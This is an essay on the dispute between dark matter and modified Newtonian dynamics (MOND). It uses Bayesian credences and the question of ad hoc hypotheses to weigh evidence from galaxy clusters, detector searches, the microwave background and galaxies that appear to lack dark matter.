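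ΛCDM limits how much halos can be adjusted. If other observations limited the speed to between 160 and 220, the flexible theory would give the interval containing 180 a probability of one third, and the rigid theory's advantage at 180 would shrink from a factor of 9 to 2.7. The penalty for flexibility therefore depends on what the theory allowed before anyone saw the data.

An added assumption also lowers a theory's likelihood if the assumption was improbable beforehand, as it was for the astronomer who thought dark matter halos were only 1 percent likely. Independent evidence for the assumption makes the theory's likelihood fall less.

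### MOND's missing mass in clusters

MOND's clearest failure is in clusters of galaxies, where the visible matter provides only about half the mass the theory needs. *Modified Newtonian Dynamics and galaxy clusters* (Combes, 2026) traces the problem to 1988, when two astronomers found that MOND could explain the Coma cluster without unseen mass only if a0 were three times larger. Using a larger a0 just for clusters would be ad hoc, because it would remove the failure but predict nothing else, and a0 would no longer be a constant of nature.

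MOND's supporters have mostly proposed unseen matter instead. Sanders suggested neutrinos with a mass of about 2 electronvolts. This was a good repair by Lakatos's standard, because physicists could test it by measuring the neutrino's mass in a laboratory. The KATRIN experiment in Germany did so and ruled the idea out.

Others turned to "sterile" neutrinos, hypothetical particles that interact even more weakly than ordinary neutrinos. With a mass of 11 electronvolts, they could supply the missing mass in clusters while MOND explained the galaxies. Combes objects that this gives up MOND's main attraction, that it needs no dark matter. That is a fair complaint about simplicity, but a law of motion or gravity like MOND does not forbid new particles. Milgrom suggested a third possibility in 2008, that clusters contain ordinary matter astronomers have not detected.

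### The Bullet Cluster

The best-known evidence against MOND comes from the Bullet Cluster, a pair of galaxy clusters that collided at more than 2,500 kilometres per second. Hot gas makes up most of the ordinary matter in a cluster. The two clusters' gas clouds ran into each other and slowed down, but their galaxies were so far apart that they passed through almost undisturbed, so the gas now lies between the two groups of galaxies.

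Astronomers locate the gas by its X-rays. They find the total mass by gravitational lensing, in which the cluster's gravity bends the light of more distant galaxies and distorts their images. In 2006 Douglas Clowe and colleagues reported that the lensing was strongest around the galaxies, although most of the ordinary matter is in the gas. They called this "a direct empirical proof of the existence of dark matter". If dark matter hardly interacts with anything except through gravity, it would have passed through the collision along with the galaxies.

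The separation does not by itself refute MOND. A MOND supporter can calculate how much "phantom" mass Newton's law would need to produce the same gravity as MOND. As Famaey and Durakovic point out, most of the phantom mass around a disk galaxy lies where there is no visible matter. The strength of the lensing is a harder problem for MOND.

*On the residual missing mass of the Bullet Cluster* (Famaey, 2026) tested this with a new lensing map based on James Webb Space Telescope images. The model contains 219 galaxies and several clouds of gas, and the gas has about 24 times the mass of the galaxies. The figures below are for everything that appears on the sky within 300 kiloparsecs of the brightest galaxy in each cluster.

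| | Main cluster | Smaller cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Mass that standard gravity needs for the lensing (solar masses) | 3.5 × 10¹⁴ | 2.3 × 10¹⁴ |
| Ordinary matter (solar masses) | 4.6 × 10¹³ | 2.8 × 10¹³ |
| Observed ratio of the two | about 7.5 | about 8 |
| Ratio that MOND produces from ordinary matter alone | 2.8 | 3.3 |

MOND provides less than half of the required effect, and doubling the mass of every galaxy did not close the gap. Famaey could match the Bullet Cluster map by adding unseen mass, centred on the galaxies and roughly equal to all the ordinary matter. Other clusters of similar size need about the same proportion of unseen mass, so the Bullet Cluster does not make MOND's shortage any larger. But it does limit what the unseen matter can be, because diffuse gas would have slowed down in the collision, whereas small dense clouds, burnt-out stars or neutrinos would have kept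 moving with the galaxies.

#### The Bonn study

Zhang, Haghi and colleagues (2026), in *Baryonic mass budgets in the central regions of the Bullet Cluster*, argue that the remnants of dead stars could supply the mass still missing under MOND in the cluster's three densest regions. This is a much weaker claim than the one Williams (2026) reported in July 2026 in *A New Study into Dark Matter in the Bullet Cluster*, that the work, led by the University of Bonn, could disprove the existence of dark matter. One co-author of the study is Indranil Banik, whose group had reported strong evidence for Newton's law from wide binaries.

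Massive elliptical galaxies and the gas in clusters contain large amounts of heavy elements, and the stars that astronomers see in clusters do not seem able to have made them all. An early generation with many massive stars could have done so, and would have left behind neutron stars and black holes too dim to see. Zhang and colleagues used a theory of star formation based on this idea to convert the galaxies' brightness in Webb images into mass. One version of the theory gave a lower limit on the mass and another gave an upper limit. In all three regions, the mass required to explain the lensing under MOND fell between these limits.

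Astronomers developed the theory of star formation independently of MOND, and the heavy elements are evidence for it, so the stellar remnants are not simply an excuse. But the agreement is a weak test, because a value could easily fall between such wide limits. Zhang and colleagues also recognise that if the remnants were concentrated near the centres of the brightest galaxies, gravity there would be almost Newtonian and the speeds of stars should fall with distance. The observed speeds stay fairly level. The explosions that create neutron stars can spread out the mass by throwing them outwards, but enough explosions to make all those neutron stars might put more heavy elements into the gas than astronomers observe. Black holes would avoid some of that difficulty, but they would probably be thrown outwards less strongly.

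Famaey's paper appeared two months earlier, so it is not a reply, but its results are hard to reconcile with the Bonn study. One way for Famaey to match the lensing map was to make the galaxies 30 times as massive and 15 times as large. Part of the conflict comes from the maps. The map Zhang and colleagues use puts 0.87 × 10¹⁴ solar masses within 250 kiloparsecs of the smaller cluster's brightest galaxy, under standard gravity. Famaey's map has 2.3 × 10¹⁴ within 300 kiloparsecs. Even allowing for the larger radius, Famaey's map implies about twice as much mass. Astronomers need to resolve this difference before they can say how many dead stars MOND would require.

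The collision is also awkward for ΛCDM, because clusters this massive rarely meet at such high speed in its simulations. Zhang and colleagues cite a discrepancy of 2.78σ. That is much less serious than a shortage of half the mass, but supporters of dark matter who present the cluster as proof should mention it.

### Dark gas in 106 clusters

Combes looked for the missing matter in a larger sample of 106 nearby clusters and groups mapped in X-rays. The temperature and density of the hot gas show how strong gravity must be to hold it in place, assuming the gas is in balance and the cluster is roughly spherical. Combes used this gravitational strength to calculate the Newtonian mass and then the mass that MOND would need, and subtracted the visible gas and stars. MOND reduced the required mass by a factor of 4 to 10, but on average 41 percent of that reduced mass was still unseen.

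Combes proposes that the unseen mass in galaxy clusters is ordinary matter, such as stellar remnants, very thin gas or small dense clouds of cold molecular gas. There is some independent reason to think so. At least 30 percent of the ordinary matter that should exist in the universe is still unaccounted for, and a small part of it would be enough to explain the unseen mass in clusters. The central peaks of unseen mass are also highest in clusters whose gas is cooling, as one would expect if hot gas turned into cold clouds.

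But the cooling seems far too slow. Suppose a cluster has a Newtonian mass of 5 × 10¹⁴ solar masses, and MOND reduces this to 10¹⁴. If 41 percent of that is unseen, the hidden matter weighs about 4 × 10¹³ solar masses. Combes sets the boundary between weak and strong cooling at 60 solar masses a year. At that rate, it would take nearly 700 billion years, or about 50 times the age of the universe, to produce that much cold gas. Most of the hidden matter would have to have formed earlier or in some other way.

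The calculation also gives impossible results in many places. In all 56 clusters without a cool core, the visible mass near the centre is greater than the total that MOND allows, which would make the unseen mass negative. Combes thinks the cause is a general formula for the mass of the central galaxy. The unseen mass also comes out negative in the outskirts of 21 of the 106 clusters, where the gas may not be in balance. These explanations are plausible, and better measurements could test them. Until then, the sample is good evidence that MOND needs extra mass in clusters, but it doesn't reliably show what that mass is.

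#### The interpolating function

The amount of unseen mass depends on how sharply gravity changes from Newton's law to Milgrom's rule near a0. Combes's figure of 41 percent uses the gradual change that McGaugh and colleagues fitted to galaxies. With a sharper change, the figure rises to 53 percent. Where the Newtonian acceleration equals a0, the gradual change strengthens gravity by a factor of 1.58 and the sharper one by only 1.27, so the sharper change requires more unseen mass.

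A sharper change from Newtonian gravity to MOND reduces the theory's conflict with the Cassini data on Saturn's orbit, which Harry Desmond, Aurélien Hees and Benoit Famaey examined in 2024. But it leaves MOND's supporters with more missing mass to explain in galaxy clusters.

Physicists could legitimately fit one function to all the data, since they measure other unknown quantities this way. Choosing one function for Saturn, another for galaxies and a third for clusters would be ad hoc, and MOND would lose the rigidity that makes its success with galaxies impressive. Zhang and colleagues use the same function for galaxies and clusters, but they mention that clusters might need a different one.

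### The search for dark matter particles

Supporters of dark matter also have a failure to explain, since physicists have been looking for the particles since the 1980s without finding them. The LUX-ZEPLIN experiment (LZ), nearly a mile underground in South Dakota, uses 10 tonnes of liquid xenon, which would give off a flash of light if a particle hit a nucleus. A researcher quoted by Sanford Lab, which houses the experiment, says it is over 3 million times more sensitive than the detectors from early in that researcher's career.

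Kahlhoefer, von Krosigk and colleagues (2026), in *Hunting dark matter*, explain how to calculate the number of collisions to expect. In simplified form,

collisions per second = N × (ρ/m) × v × σ

N is the number of nuclei in the detector, ρ the density of dark matter near the Earth, m the mass of one particle and v its speed. The cross-section σ is the effective area that each nucleus presents to a passing particle. Observations of the Milky Way give rough values for ρ and v, but not for m or σ. If σ were a thousand times smaller, the detector would record a thousandth as many collisions, but the galaxy would rotate the same way.

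Light particles can also go undetected because they hit too softly. At the highest speed expected in the Milky Way, a particle as heavy as a proton could give a xenon nucleus only about 0.1 kiloelectronvolts (keV) of energy. The most recent LZ search for light dark matter covered energies from 1 to 6 keV. *Searches for Light Dark Matter and Evidence of Coherent Elastic Neutrino-Nucleus Scattering* (2026) reports that the search found no significant excess from particles with about 3 to 10 times the proton's mass, and set the strictest limits so far on how strongly some of them could interact with ordinary matter. LZ detected neutrinos from the Sun in the same data, and these produce similarly faint signals, so the detector can register signals this faint.

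#### One event and a dozen explanations

In September 2026 LZ (2026) announced a single unexplained collision with an energy of about 248 keV. Its significance is 2.6σ after allowing for the number of models the team tested. In SLAC's *LZ sees surprising result in search for dark matter* (2026), the LZ spokesperson says the team is not claiming to have seen dark matter. The article also describes 2.6σ as a 0.5 percent chance that known background could explain the event, but more exactly it is the chance that background alone would produce something at least as striking. As telescoper (2026) pointed out in *Has LZ seen a WIMP?* on the day of the announcement, an event can be unlikely to come from known background without being likely to come from dark matter.

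Theorists quickly showed that many different particles could explain the LUX-ZEPLIN event. According to SLAC, a WIMP that caused the event would probably have at least 200 times the proton's mass. Lou and Lu (2026), in *Fermionic Dark Matter Absorption and the High-Energy Event in LUX-ZEPLIN*, propose instead that a xenon nucleus absorbed a particle about a quarter as heavy as a proton. The two masses differ by a factor of more than 700. *Exothermic dark matter and the 248 keV nuclear recoil in LUX-ZEPLIN* (2026) cites more than a dozen papers on the event, including models based on dark photons, supersymmetry and an extra dimension.

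*A closer look at the LZ 248 keV event* (2026) tested models in which cosmic rays knock dark matter to high speed, and found that they could not explain the event well. For over two decades, the DAMA/LIBRA experiment has reported a yearly rise and fall in its signal, which dark matter might cause. Although a detection would support the dark matter theory, Kahlhoefer and colleagues do not count this result as one, because other experiments contradict it under most of the usual assumptions.

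#### How little a null result costs

Suppose a physicist has a credence of 0.9 in particle dark matter and 0.1 in an alternative that predicts no detection. An experiment would have a 95 percent chance of detecting the particle if its mass and cross-section were within a certain range, and no chance otherwise. If the experiment finds nothing, how much the physicist should lower their credence in particle dark matter depends on how probable they thought that range was, given that the particle exists.

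| Probability that the particle was in the searched range, if it exists | Probability of finding nothing, if it exists | Credence in dark matter afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 20 percent | 0.81 | 0.88 |
| 50 percent | 0.525 | 0.83 |
| 90 percent | 0.145 | 0.57 |
| 100 percent | 0.05 | 0.31 |

In the first row, the physicist's credence falls by only 0.02, although the probability that the particle is in the searched range, if it exists, falls from 20 percent to about 1 percent. The search is strong evidence against one kind of particle but weak evidence against dark matter in general. The small losses add up, though, and after five such searches, each covering 20 percent of the remaining possibilities, the physicist's credence should be 0.76.

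The physicist has to choose the row before the search. WIMPs were the favourite candidate for many years, and someone who thought they were 90 percent likely to be within reach of the detectors cannot decide after a null result that the probability was really 20 percent. That change would be ad hoc even if 20 percent was the better estimate all along. But the astronomical case for dark matter never depended on any interaction besides gravity, so a physicist who started in the first row can reasonably stay confident that dark matter exists.

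In *Assessing an Alternative Cosmology*, Merritt thinks the failed searches should count for more because MOND exists. He borrows the argument from the philosopher Paul Feyerabend, who held that a failure is harder to explain away when a successful rival accounts for it naturally. A rival does matter, because it gives physicists a reason not to start with nearly all their credence in dark matter, but it doesn't change the table's probabilities of finding nothing.

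### Stars and gas in simulations

Feedback in galaxy simulations is a more serious source of flexibility for ΛCDM than the unknown particle. Supernovae and stellar winds act on scales far too small for a simulation of a whole galaxy to follow, so programmers replace them with approximate rules. Merritt gives the example of the "efficiency", a number that sets how much of a supernova's energy goes into the surrounding gas. If a simulation produces the wrong kind of galaxy, programmers can change this number and rerun the simulation.

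Merritt contrasts this with the baryonic Tully-Fisher relation, which links a galaxy's visible mass to its rotation speed. Milgrom derived the relation in 1983, before astronomers had measured it, while supporters of ΛCDM spent decades improving their simulations to get close to it. Merritt thinks even a perfect match would not support their theory, because they would have reached it by adjusting the simulations.

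This objection is strong only when modellers adjust a simulation to match the same observations that they then cite as its success. If they set the efficiency by matching the number of galaxies of each mass, and then leave it alone, the resulting rotation speeds are a real test. Feedback is also a better-supported assumption than an invisible planet was, because supernovae certainly exist.

A recent study in *Nature Astronomy* shows that simulations can fail to match observations even when they are adjustable. Researchers led by the Shanghai Astronomical Observatory measured the dark matter in 136 nearby galaxies from the motions of stars near the centre and gas farther out. According to the Chinese news report *最新暗物质研究为星系形成理论提供关键检验* (郑, 2026), simulations agreed fairly well with the smaller galaxies but put too much dark matter in the centres of massive ones. The excess reached out to about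 10 kiloparsecs in large galaxies and beyond 50 kiloparsecs in the heaviest. It appeared in simulations with ordinary cold dark matter and in those with dark matter particles that collide with one another.

The researchers suspect that the simulations leave out some important way in which ordinary matter affects dark matter, and they do not think their result disproves dark matter. Their suspicion is a sensible first guess, because physicists understand star formation and gas flows in galaxies less well than how cold dark matter clumps. It will become an ad hoc defence if modellers merely add whatever effect removes the excess. A better repair would also predict something else that astronomers could check, such as how the excess should vary with a galaxy's history. MOND gains support only if its own predictions match the motions in these galaxies better, which is a separate question from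 whether the simulations fail.

### Which theory is more ad hoc?

Philosophers who have applied such standards to the whole dispute disagree. Merritt thinks that MOND's supporters predict observations, while dark matter's supporters adjust their assumptions to fit them afterwards. Astronomers who use dark matter assume that it is present, in Milgrom's words, "in whatever quantities and space distribution is needed". MOND's supporters can calculate a galaxy's rotation curve from its visible matter alone, which no one using ΛCDM can do. Merritt counts only one important anomaly for MOND, in galaxy clusters, and at least half a dozen for the standard model.

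Merritt supports this with Lakatos's remark that "the only relevant evidence is the evidence anticipated by a theory". That rule is too strict, because an observation supports a theory that made it probable without being fitted to it, whichever came first. Astronomers had known about Mercury's extra 43 arcseconds per century for more than 50 years when Einstein explained them, and they were still excellent evidence for general relativity because Einstein had nothing to adjust.

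The same standard also counts against MOND in places, since both the unseen mass in clusters and the extra field that lets a relativistic version reproduce the microwave background were added to fit the data. Counting anomalies doesn't help much, because a theory that leaves half the mass in every large cluster unexplained may have a more serious problem than one with six smaller puzzles.

Duerr and Wolf reach the opposite verdict, that MOND and its successors are "severely ad hoc", and more so than ΛCDM. They use the philosopher Samuel Schindler's account, which counts a hypothesis as ad hoc if it does not fit well with accepted theory and known facts. Nothing else in physics implies MOND's constant a0 or its change of law at low accelerations, whereas dark matter leaves general relativity unchanged. They also deny that Karl Popper's philosophy helps the case for MOND, although MOND's supporters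 often cite it. Popper valued bold predictions but did not think that passing a test made a theory probably true.

Other critics think the best argument for MOND is its unexpected success. Milgrom designed the rule to explain flat rotation curves, but it also explained patterns it was not designed for, which would be surprising if it were completely wrong. The critics answer that this argument loses its force when scientists already know another theory that might explain the same patterns. They are right that the success doesn't settle the matter, but it is still some evidence for MOND unless dark matter makes the patterns just as probable. Scientists A and B disagreed about that probability when they gave the radial acceleration relation likelihoods of 0.3 and 0.02 under dark matter.

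Merritt is partly addressing a different question from Duerr and Wolf. A theory's poor fit with the rest of physics is a reason to give it a low prior, while its successful predictions raise its credence through the likelihood. MOND can deserve both a low prior and a large increase in credence for its predictions about galaxies. A scientist who started with odds of 20 to 1 against MOND because it clashes with general relativity has already counted that clash, and should not count it again by dismissing MOND's predictions as ad hoc.

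## Ask whether further evidence would bring the sides together

The invented scientists A and B ended with credences of 0.87 and 0.04 in dark matter. If further observations would close that gap, their different starting points matter less. Updating by Bayes' rule brings people's credences together only under certain conditions.

### When Bayes' rule leads to agreement

In 1962 David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved that two people who apply Bayes' rule to the same endless stream of observations will eventually make almost identical predictions about what comes next, provided that neither gives zero probability to anything the other considers possible. In 1982 Haim Gaifman and Marc Snir proved a related result, that each person's credence in the true hypothesis will approach 1 if the observations can distinguish between the hypotheses.

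Neither theorem indicates how long this will take. The guarantee also has exceptions, although both people give them a total probability of zero.

The condition about zero probabilities excludes dogmatists, such as someone whose credence in MOND is exactly 0. No observation can raise that credence, because zero multiplied by any Bayes factor is zero. In a long series of similar tests, the condition also requires agreement about likelihoods. If one person is certain that a test will come out positive 60 percent of the time when dark matter exists, and another is certain of 50 percent, each has ruled out a long-run result that the other allows.

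Suppose A and B run a series of independent tests and agree that each result is three times as probable under the dark matter hypothesis as under modified gravity.

| Number of tests | A's credence in dark matter | B's credence in dark matter | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.87 | 0.04 | 0.83 |
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.12 | 0.83 |
| 2 | 0.98 | 0.29 | 0.70 |
| 3 | 0.99 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| 5 | 0.999 | 0.92 | 0.08 |

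Five tests multiply the odds by 3⁵, or 243, which turns B's odds of 22.5 to 1 against dark matter into 10.8 to 1 in favour. The first test barely narrows the gap between A's and B's credences, so an outsider who checked after one result might wrongly conclude that evidence had no effect on the disagreement. A's odds stay 150 times as high as B's throughout, and the credences come together only because both are approaching 1.

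If B instead considers each result equally probable under both hypotheses, B's Bayes factor is 1 and B's probability stays at 0.04 however many tests are run. A's probability still rises to 0.999, so the same five tests widen the gap to 0.96.

The tests must also be independent. Measurements of the same pattern by five telescopes don't provide five separate factors of 3 if they all rely on the same disputed assumption.

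### When likelihoods are in dispute

Economists Daron Acemoglu, Victor Chernozhukov and Muhamet Yildiz showed in a 2016 model that people can still disagree substantially after an infinite number of observations if they are even slightly unsure how probable each observation is under each hypothesis.

With unlimited data, both people would know exactly how often each result occurs, but they could still disagree about what that frequency means. Suppose astronomers eventually establish that 80 percent of dwarf galaxies have higher accelerations than the radial acceleration relation predicts. One person thinks this figure is three times as likely if dark matter exists as it is under MOND. Another thinks it is equally likely under MOND, because many dwarfs may be disturbed. Measuring another million dwarfs would confirm the 80 percent without changing either opinion.

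A and B already agree that large disk galaxies follow the relation, so another thousand examples would barely affect their disagreement. They disagree about whether feedback could produce the relation. A convincing simulation could settle that and close much of the gap between them, so better computer models could help more than further observations of these galaxies.

### The peaks in the microwave background

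The cosmic microwave background comes closer to meeting the conditions for agreement. The early universe was so smooth that fairly simple equations accurately describe its slight unevenness, and there were no exploding stars to model. Cosmologists can therefore agree on what ΛCDM predicts for any given set of parameters.

Before atoms formed, light and ordinary matter made up a hot fluid. Gravity pulled this fluid into the denser regions and the light's pressure pushed it out again, producing sound waves. When atoms formed, the light escaped and carried an imprint of the waves. A graph of how strongly the light's temperature varies at different angular scales therefore has a series of peaks. The first peak comes from waves that had compressed once by then, the second from waves that had compressed and rebounded, and the third from waves that had compressed again.

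Without dark matter, the waves fade at smaller scales and each peak should be lower than the one before. Dark matter is not affected by the pressure of light, so its gravity keeps pulling the fluid inwards. This strengthens the compressions and makes the third peak about as high as the second.

#### McGaugh's forecast

MOND alone cannot predict these peaks, so in 1999 McGaugh assumed that the missing relativistic theory would behave in the early universe like general relativity without cold dark matter. Using this stand-in, which he called "No-CDM", he predicted that the first peak would be much higher than the second.

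The observations agreed. According to *What we have here is a failure to communicate*, McGaugh's later account, ΛCDM allowed a ratio of at most 2.06 between the two peaks, and the measured ratio was higher. Cosmologists kept the model by raising their estimate of the density of ordinary matter, because a higher density strengthens the first peak relative to the second. In the units they use, the consensus estimate had been 0.0125 ± 0.0005, and the microwave background now requires 0.0224 ± 0.0001.

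Cosmologists had some independent support for the change, because recent measurements of deuterium left over from the Big Bang agree with the higher density. McGaugh objects that the deuterium results agreed only after observers knew the "right" answer. His objection is a reason to check the measurements, but it doesn't show that they are wrong. Lithium still does not fit well. McGaugh's forecast deserves credit because he made it before the data came in and it had almost no adjustable parameters.

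#### The third peak

No-CDM then failed. It implied that the second peak would be 1.9 times as high as the third, while ΛCDM implied a ratio of 1.1. An early compilation of measurements, published in 2003, gave 1.03 ± 0.20. If the error follows a bell curve, that result is about 12,000 times as probable under ΛCDM as under No-CDM.

McGaugh argues that ΛCDM deserves little credit because its adjustable parameters could have fitted many different ratios. If ΛCDM had allowed every ratio from 0.5 to 2.5 equally, its advantage over No-CDM would fall from about 12,000 to about 3,200. This reduction by a factor of about 4 would still leave ΛCDM far ahead. Such large numbers shouldn't be taken literally, since an overlooked error in the measurement is much more likely than 1 in 3,200. But later experiments confirmed the high third peak, and the European Space Agency's Planck satellite measured it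 precisely.

In 2006, when the evidence was still improving, McGaugh responded to an unwelcome result as a scientist should, by writing that the most natural interpretation was a mass component that does not interact with light.

McGaugh had a fair complaint about how critics used No-CDM. When it predicted the second peak correctly, they replied that this was not really a prediction of MOND, but when it got the third wrong, some of them counted the failure against MOND. If No-CDM represents MOND, then MOND had one success and one failure. Otherwise, neither result tests MOND directly, and MOND has failed to explain the pattern of peaks.

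#### An argument by email

In *Dark Matter vs. Modified Gravity*, the physicist Sean Carroll published an email debate he had with McGaugh and Rainer Plaga before Planck's results. Carroll saw three possible explanations for the high third peak: something other than ordinary matter produces gravity, gravity can pull towards places where its sources are not, or the measurements are wrong. McGaugh broadly accepted the list and expected Planck to confirm the measurements.

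Carroll thought the second explanation so implausible that the data established the existence of non-baryonic dark matter. McGaugh replied that it was just as implausible for dark matter to be distributed in galaxies so that a simple formula described their motions. He objected to giving the third peak 100 percent of the weight and galaxies none.

Carroll answered that galaxies are complicated and the microwave background is simple, so the background is the better place to look for a clear verdict. That is a good reason to give the background more weight, but not to ignore galaxies, where Carroll agreed that dark matter faces important challenges. Carroll was defending only the claim that non-baryonic dark matter exists, while allowing that gravity might also need changing, and McGaugh was not specifically defending MOND. The exchange ended with a one-line message from McGaugh, "Science is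 dead," but part of the disagreement would have gone away if both had stated their credences in these separate claims.

### A relativistic theory built to fit

In 2021 Constantinos Skordis and Tom Złośnik published the Aether-Scalar-Tensor theory, which does reproduce the main pattern of peaks. It adds two fields to Einstein's theory. In the early universe, one field's energy thins out just as matter does when space expands, so it can act like cold dark matter. In galaxies, the fields produce MOND's stronger gravity.

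Skordis and Złośnik's theory removes the objection that no relativistic version of MOND could match the microwave background. But they knew the pattern and designed the theory to fit it, so the fit is much weaker evidence than a successful prediction would have been.

Suppose that in 1999 a MOND supporter thought there was a 5 percent chance that the missing relativistic theory would contain a field resembling dark matter. The likelihood of the high third peak under MOND would then have been about 0.05. After seeing the 2021 theory, the supporter might decide that 5 percent had been too low. But the theory wouldn't justify raising the likelihood to 1, because many other relativistic theories that reproduce MOND in galaxies would have given a low third peak.

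It is also unclear whether a theory of this kind avoids dark matter. In the emails, Carroll discussed the similar field in TeVeS, the older relativistic theory, and called it a contrived form of "non-baryonic dark matter". A source of gravity that moves independently of ordinary matter plays much of the role that cosmologists give to dark matter. So the two camps have moved closer on the early universe than their labels suggest.

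#### Does it matter which came first?

The philosopher Peter Lipton argued that we have a reason to prefer predictions to explanations devised afterwards, because a scientist who already knows the result may bend a theory to fit it, and outsiders may not notice. A scientist who predicts the result cannot have done this, so the date of a prediction is useful evidence about how the theory was built. But an old observation can still be excellent evidence if nothing in the theory could be adjusted to fit it, as with Mercury's orbit.

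By this standard, McGaugh's forecast of the second peak counts for more than the explanation cosmologists gave later. The third peak is a less one-sided test than McGaugh suggests. In the 2023 account, McGaugh wrote that for ΛCDM "this isn't even a test", because the model could fit so many values. But the same account includes a ratio that ΛCDM predicted before the data came in, and McGaugh had written in the earlier emails: "A low third peak would have falsified LCDM. It survives that test." The statement in the emails is more accurate, because once cosmologists had used the first two peaks to set the density of ordinary matter, ΛCDM could fit a narrower range of values for the third peak, and a narrower range still for the smaller peaks that Planck measured.

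#### The neutron-star merger of 2017

An observation can settle part of a dispute quickly when everyone agrees on what a theory predicts. On 17 August 2017, detectors recorded gravitational waves from two merging neutron stars about 130 million light-years away. Gamma rays from the same event arrived 1.7 seconds later. Unless the two signals set out at very different times, such a small gap over that distance means their speeds differed by at most about one part in a million billion.

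In the original TeVeS and some similar theories, light responds to the extra gravity that imitates dark matter, but gravitational waves do not. Sibel Boran and colleagues calculated in 2018 that, under these theories, the two signals should have arrived about 400 days apart. No plausible adjustment could reduce that gap to the observed 1.7 seconds, so theorists gave up the original TeVeS.

The merger somewhat lowered MOND's credibility by ruling out one of the best-developed ways to extend it into a relativistic theory. It did not refute Milgrom's rule, which has no implications for gravitational waves until someone adds such a theory. Skordis and Złośnik designed their later theory to pass this test too.

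Agreement is harder when a theory's prediction is unclear, as a more recent test shows. Sabine's Newsletter reports a 2026 study by Gallardo and colleagues, who used the speeds at which pairs of galaxy clusters approach each other to measure how gravity weakens with distance. The pull was consistent with an inverse-square law, as in standard gravity. Under MOND, the pull of an isolated mass weakens more slowly, in inverse proportion to distance. But when the pull of surrounding matter dominates, MOND also gives an inverse-square law, with a larger gravitational constant. Without an agreed MOND cosmology, supporters can dispute how strong that outside pull should be. The result counts against MOND, but nobody can yet calculate a Bayes factor that both sides would accept.

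### Galaxies that seem to lack dark matter

DF2, DF4 and DF9 seem to offer a cleaner test. They lie in the same part of the sky as the large galaxy NGC 1052, in a line of about a dozen faint galaxies. Astronomers estimate their masses from the velocity dispersion, the spread in the speeds of a galaxy's stars towards or away from the Earth.

Keim, van Dokkum and colleagues (2026), in *A Third Galaxy Missing Dark Matter along a Trail of Galaxies*, observed DF9 for five hours with one of the Keck telescopes in Hawaii. They measured a velocity spread of 8.7 kilometres per second in the galaxy's light. After removing the effects of rotation and turbulence in individual stars, and of stars orbiting one another in pairs, they obtained 6.5 kilometres per second, with a likely range of 2.2 to 10.4. Under Newton's law, the stars' own mass would produce a spread of 8.3, and a normal dark matter halo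 would raise that to about 24. With the same corrections, DF2 and DF4 have spreads of 6.3 and 7.8.

#### How a galaxy could lose its dark matter

The leading explanation is a "bullet dwarf" collision, a small version of the Bullet Cluster. Two gas-rich dwarf galaxies met at high speed some 8 billion years ago. Their stars and dark matter passed through each other, while their gas collided and stayed behind. The gas then formed new galaxies that contained almost no dark matter.

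This explanation has had some success with predictions. According to *Kinematic Confirmation of a Remarkable Linear Trail of Galaxies* (2025), simulations had produced a line of small galaxies before astronomers discovered this one. The galaxies' speeds should also change steadily along the line, and Vaz, Levitskiy and colleagues report in *The Rogue One* (2026) that five of the seven brightest follow this trend. Keim's collaborators had predicted in 2022 that other members would lack dark matter too, and DF9 was the first chance to check. If predictions made in advance are the gold standard, as McGaugh says, this explanation deserves credit as well.

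However, it is weaker evidence for the collision than for a common origin. Keim and colleagues point out that several other processes could have separated the galaxies from their dark matter, such as a merger of larger galaxies that threw out streams of gas. Vaz and colleagues add that the star clusters in DF2 vary more in chemical composition than one would expect if they had all formed from the same gas.

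#### The problem for MOND

No collision can remove a law of gravity. For an isolated galaxy with low internal accelerations, whose stars move equally in all directions, MOND gives a velocity dispersion σ of

σ⁴ = (4/81)GMa0

For DF9's 1.4 × 10⁸ solar masses of stars, this is about 18 kilometres per second. The measured value is almost 3 standard deviations lower. DF2 and DF4 have similar masses and similarly low dispersions, so a chance error in one measurement cannot explain all three.

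MOND's prediction for a small galaxy is lower if another galaxy is close, because the outside pull weakens the small galaxy's own gravity. Milgrom worked out this external field effect for star clusters in the Milky Way, and *A new formulation of the external field effect in MOND* applies it to DF2 and DF4. As a rough illustration, a large galaxy whose gas orbits at 210 kilometres per second exerts a pull of about 0.15 a0 at a distance of 80 kiloparsecs. This would lower the prediction for DF9 by about a quarter, to 14 kilometres per second, which is only about 2σ too high. At 1,000 kiloparsecs, the pull would be about a hundredth of a0 and would make little difference.

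The strength of the evidence therefore depends on where DF9 is and on how likely a supporter of dark matter thought a DF9 without a halo was before the measurement. The table gives approximate Bayes factors for dark matter over MOND.

| Prior probability that DF9 has no halo, if dark matter exists | If DF9 is isolated | If DF9 is close to a large galaxy |
|---|---|---|
| 90 percent | 60 | 5 |
| 50 percent | 35 | 3 |
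| 10 percent | 7 | 0.6 |

Someone who took the collision seriously and thinks DF9 is isolated should count the measurement as strong evidence against MOND. Someone who doubted the collision and thinks DF9 is close to NGC 1052 should count it as slight evidence for MOND, because a normal halo fits it even less well than MOND does.

#### Where are they?

Early critics thought DF2 was only 13 million parsecs away, which would reduce the estimated mass of its stars and might remove the puzzle. Vaz and colleagues report that later measurements by several methods support a distance of roughly 16 to 22 million parsecs. A change of that size makes little difference to DF9's apparent lack of dark matter, but MOND's prediction depends strongly on how far these galaxies are from NGC 1052.

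In the collision scenario, the line of galaxies is about 2 million parsecs long and points mostly away from us. *New Measurements of Distances to Galaxies in the NGC 1052 Field* (2026) notes that most of these galaxies would then lie outside the NGC 1052 group, which is only about 0.8 million parsecs across. The alternative is that they belong to the group and line up by chance, which is very improbable. Vaz and colleagues think astronomers have not yet established the galaxies' order along the line of sight.

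Better measurements could reduce this disagreement. If the galaxies are spread over 2 million parsecs, most of them are too far from NGC 1052 for the external field effect to do much to reconcile them with MOND. If they are all close to NGC 1052, MOND is easier to defend and the collision explanation loses much of its support.

#### McGaugh's reply

In the October 2026 reply, posted under the name tritonstation, McGaugh suggested that tides have disturbed the galaxies, which may be slowly expanding until they fall apart. McGaugh also complained that the Quanta Magazine article had presented familiar arguments as a final blow to MOND.

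A year earlier, tritonstation (2025), in *Non-equilibrium dynamics in galaxies that appear to lack dark matter*, had argued that some ultradiffuse galaxies, but not all, might be out of equilibrium, so the suggestion was not invented to explain away DF9. There is also independent evidence for it. In 2022 a team led by Keim found that the outer parts of DF2 and DF4 are stretched and twisted, probably by NGC 1052. Keim's team took this to mean that the galaxies have no heavy halo to protect them. But in MOND a dwarf is also fragile when a strong outside pull weakens its own gravity.

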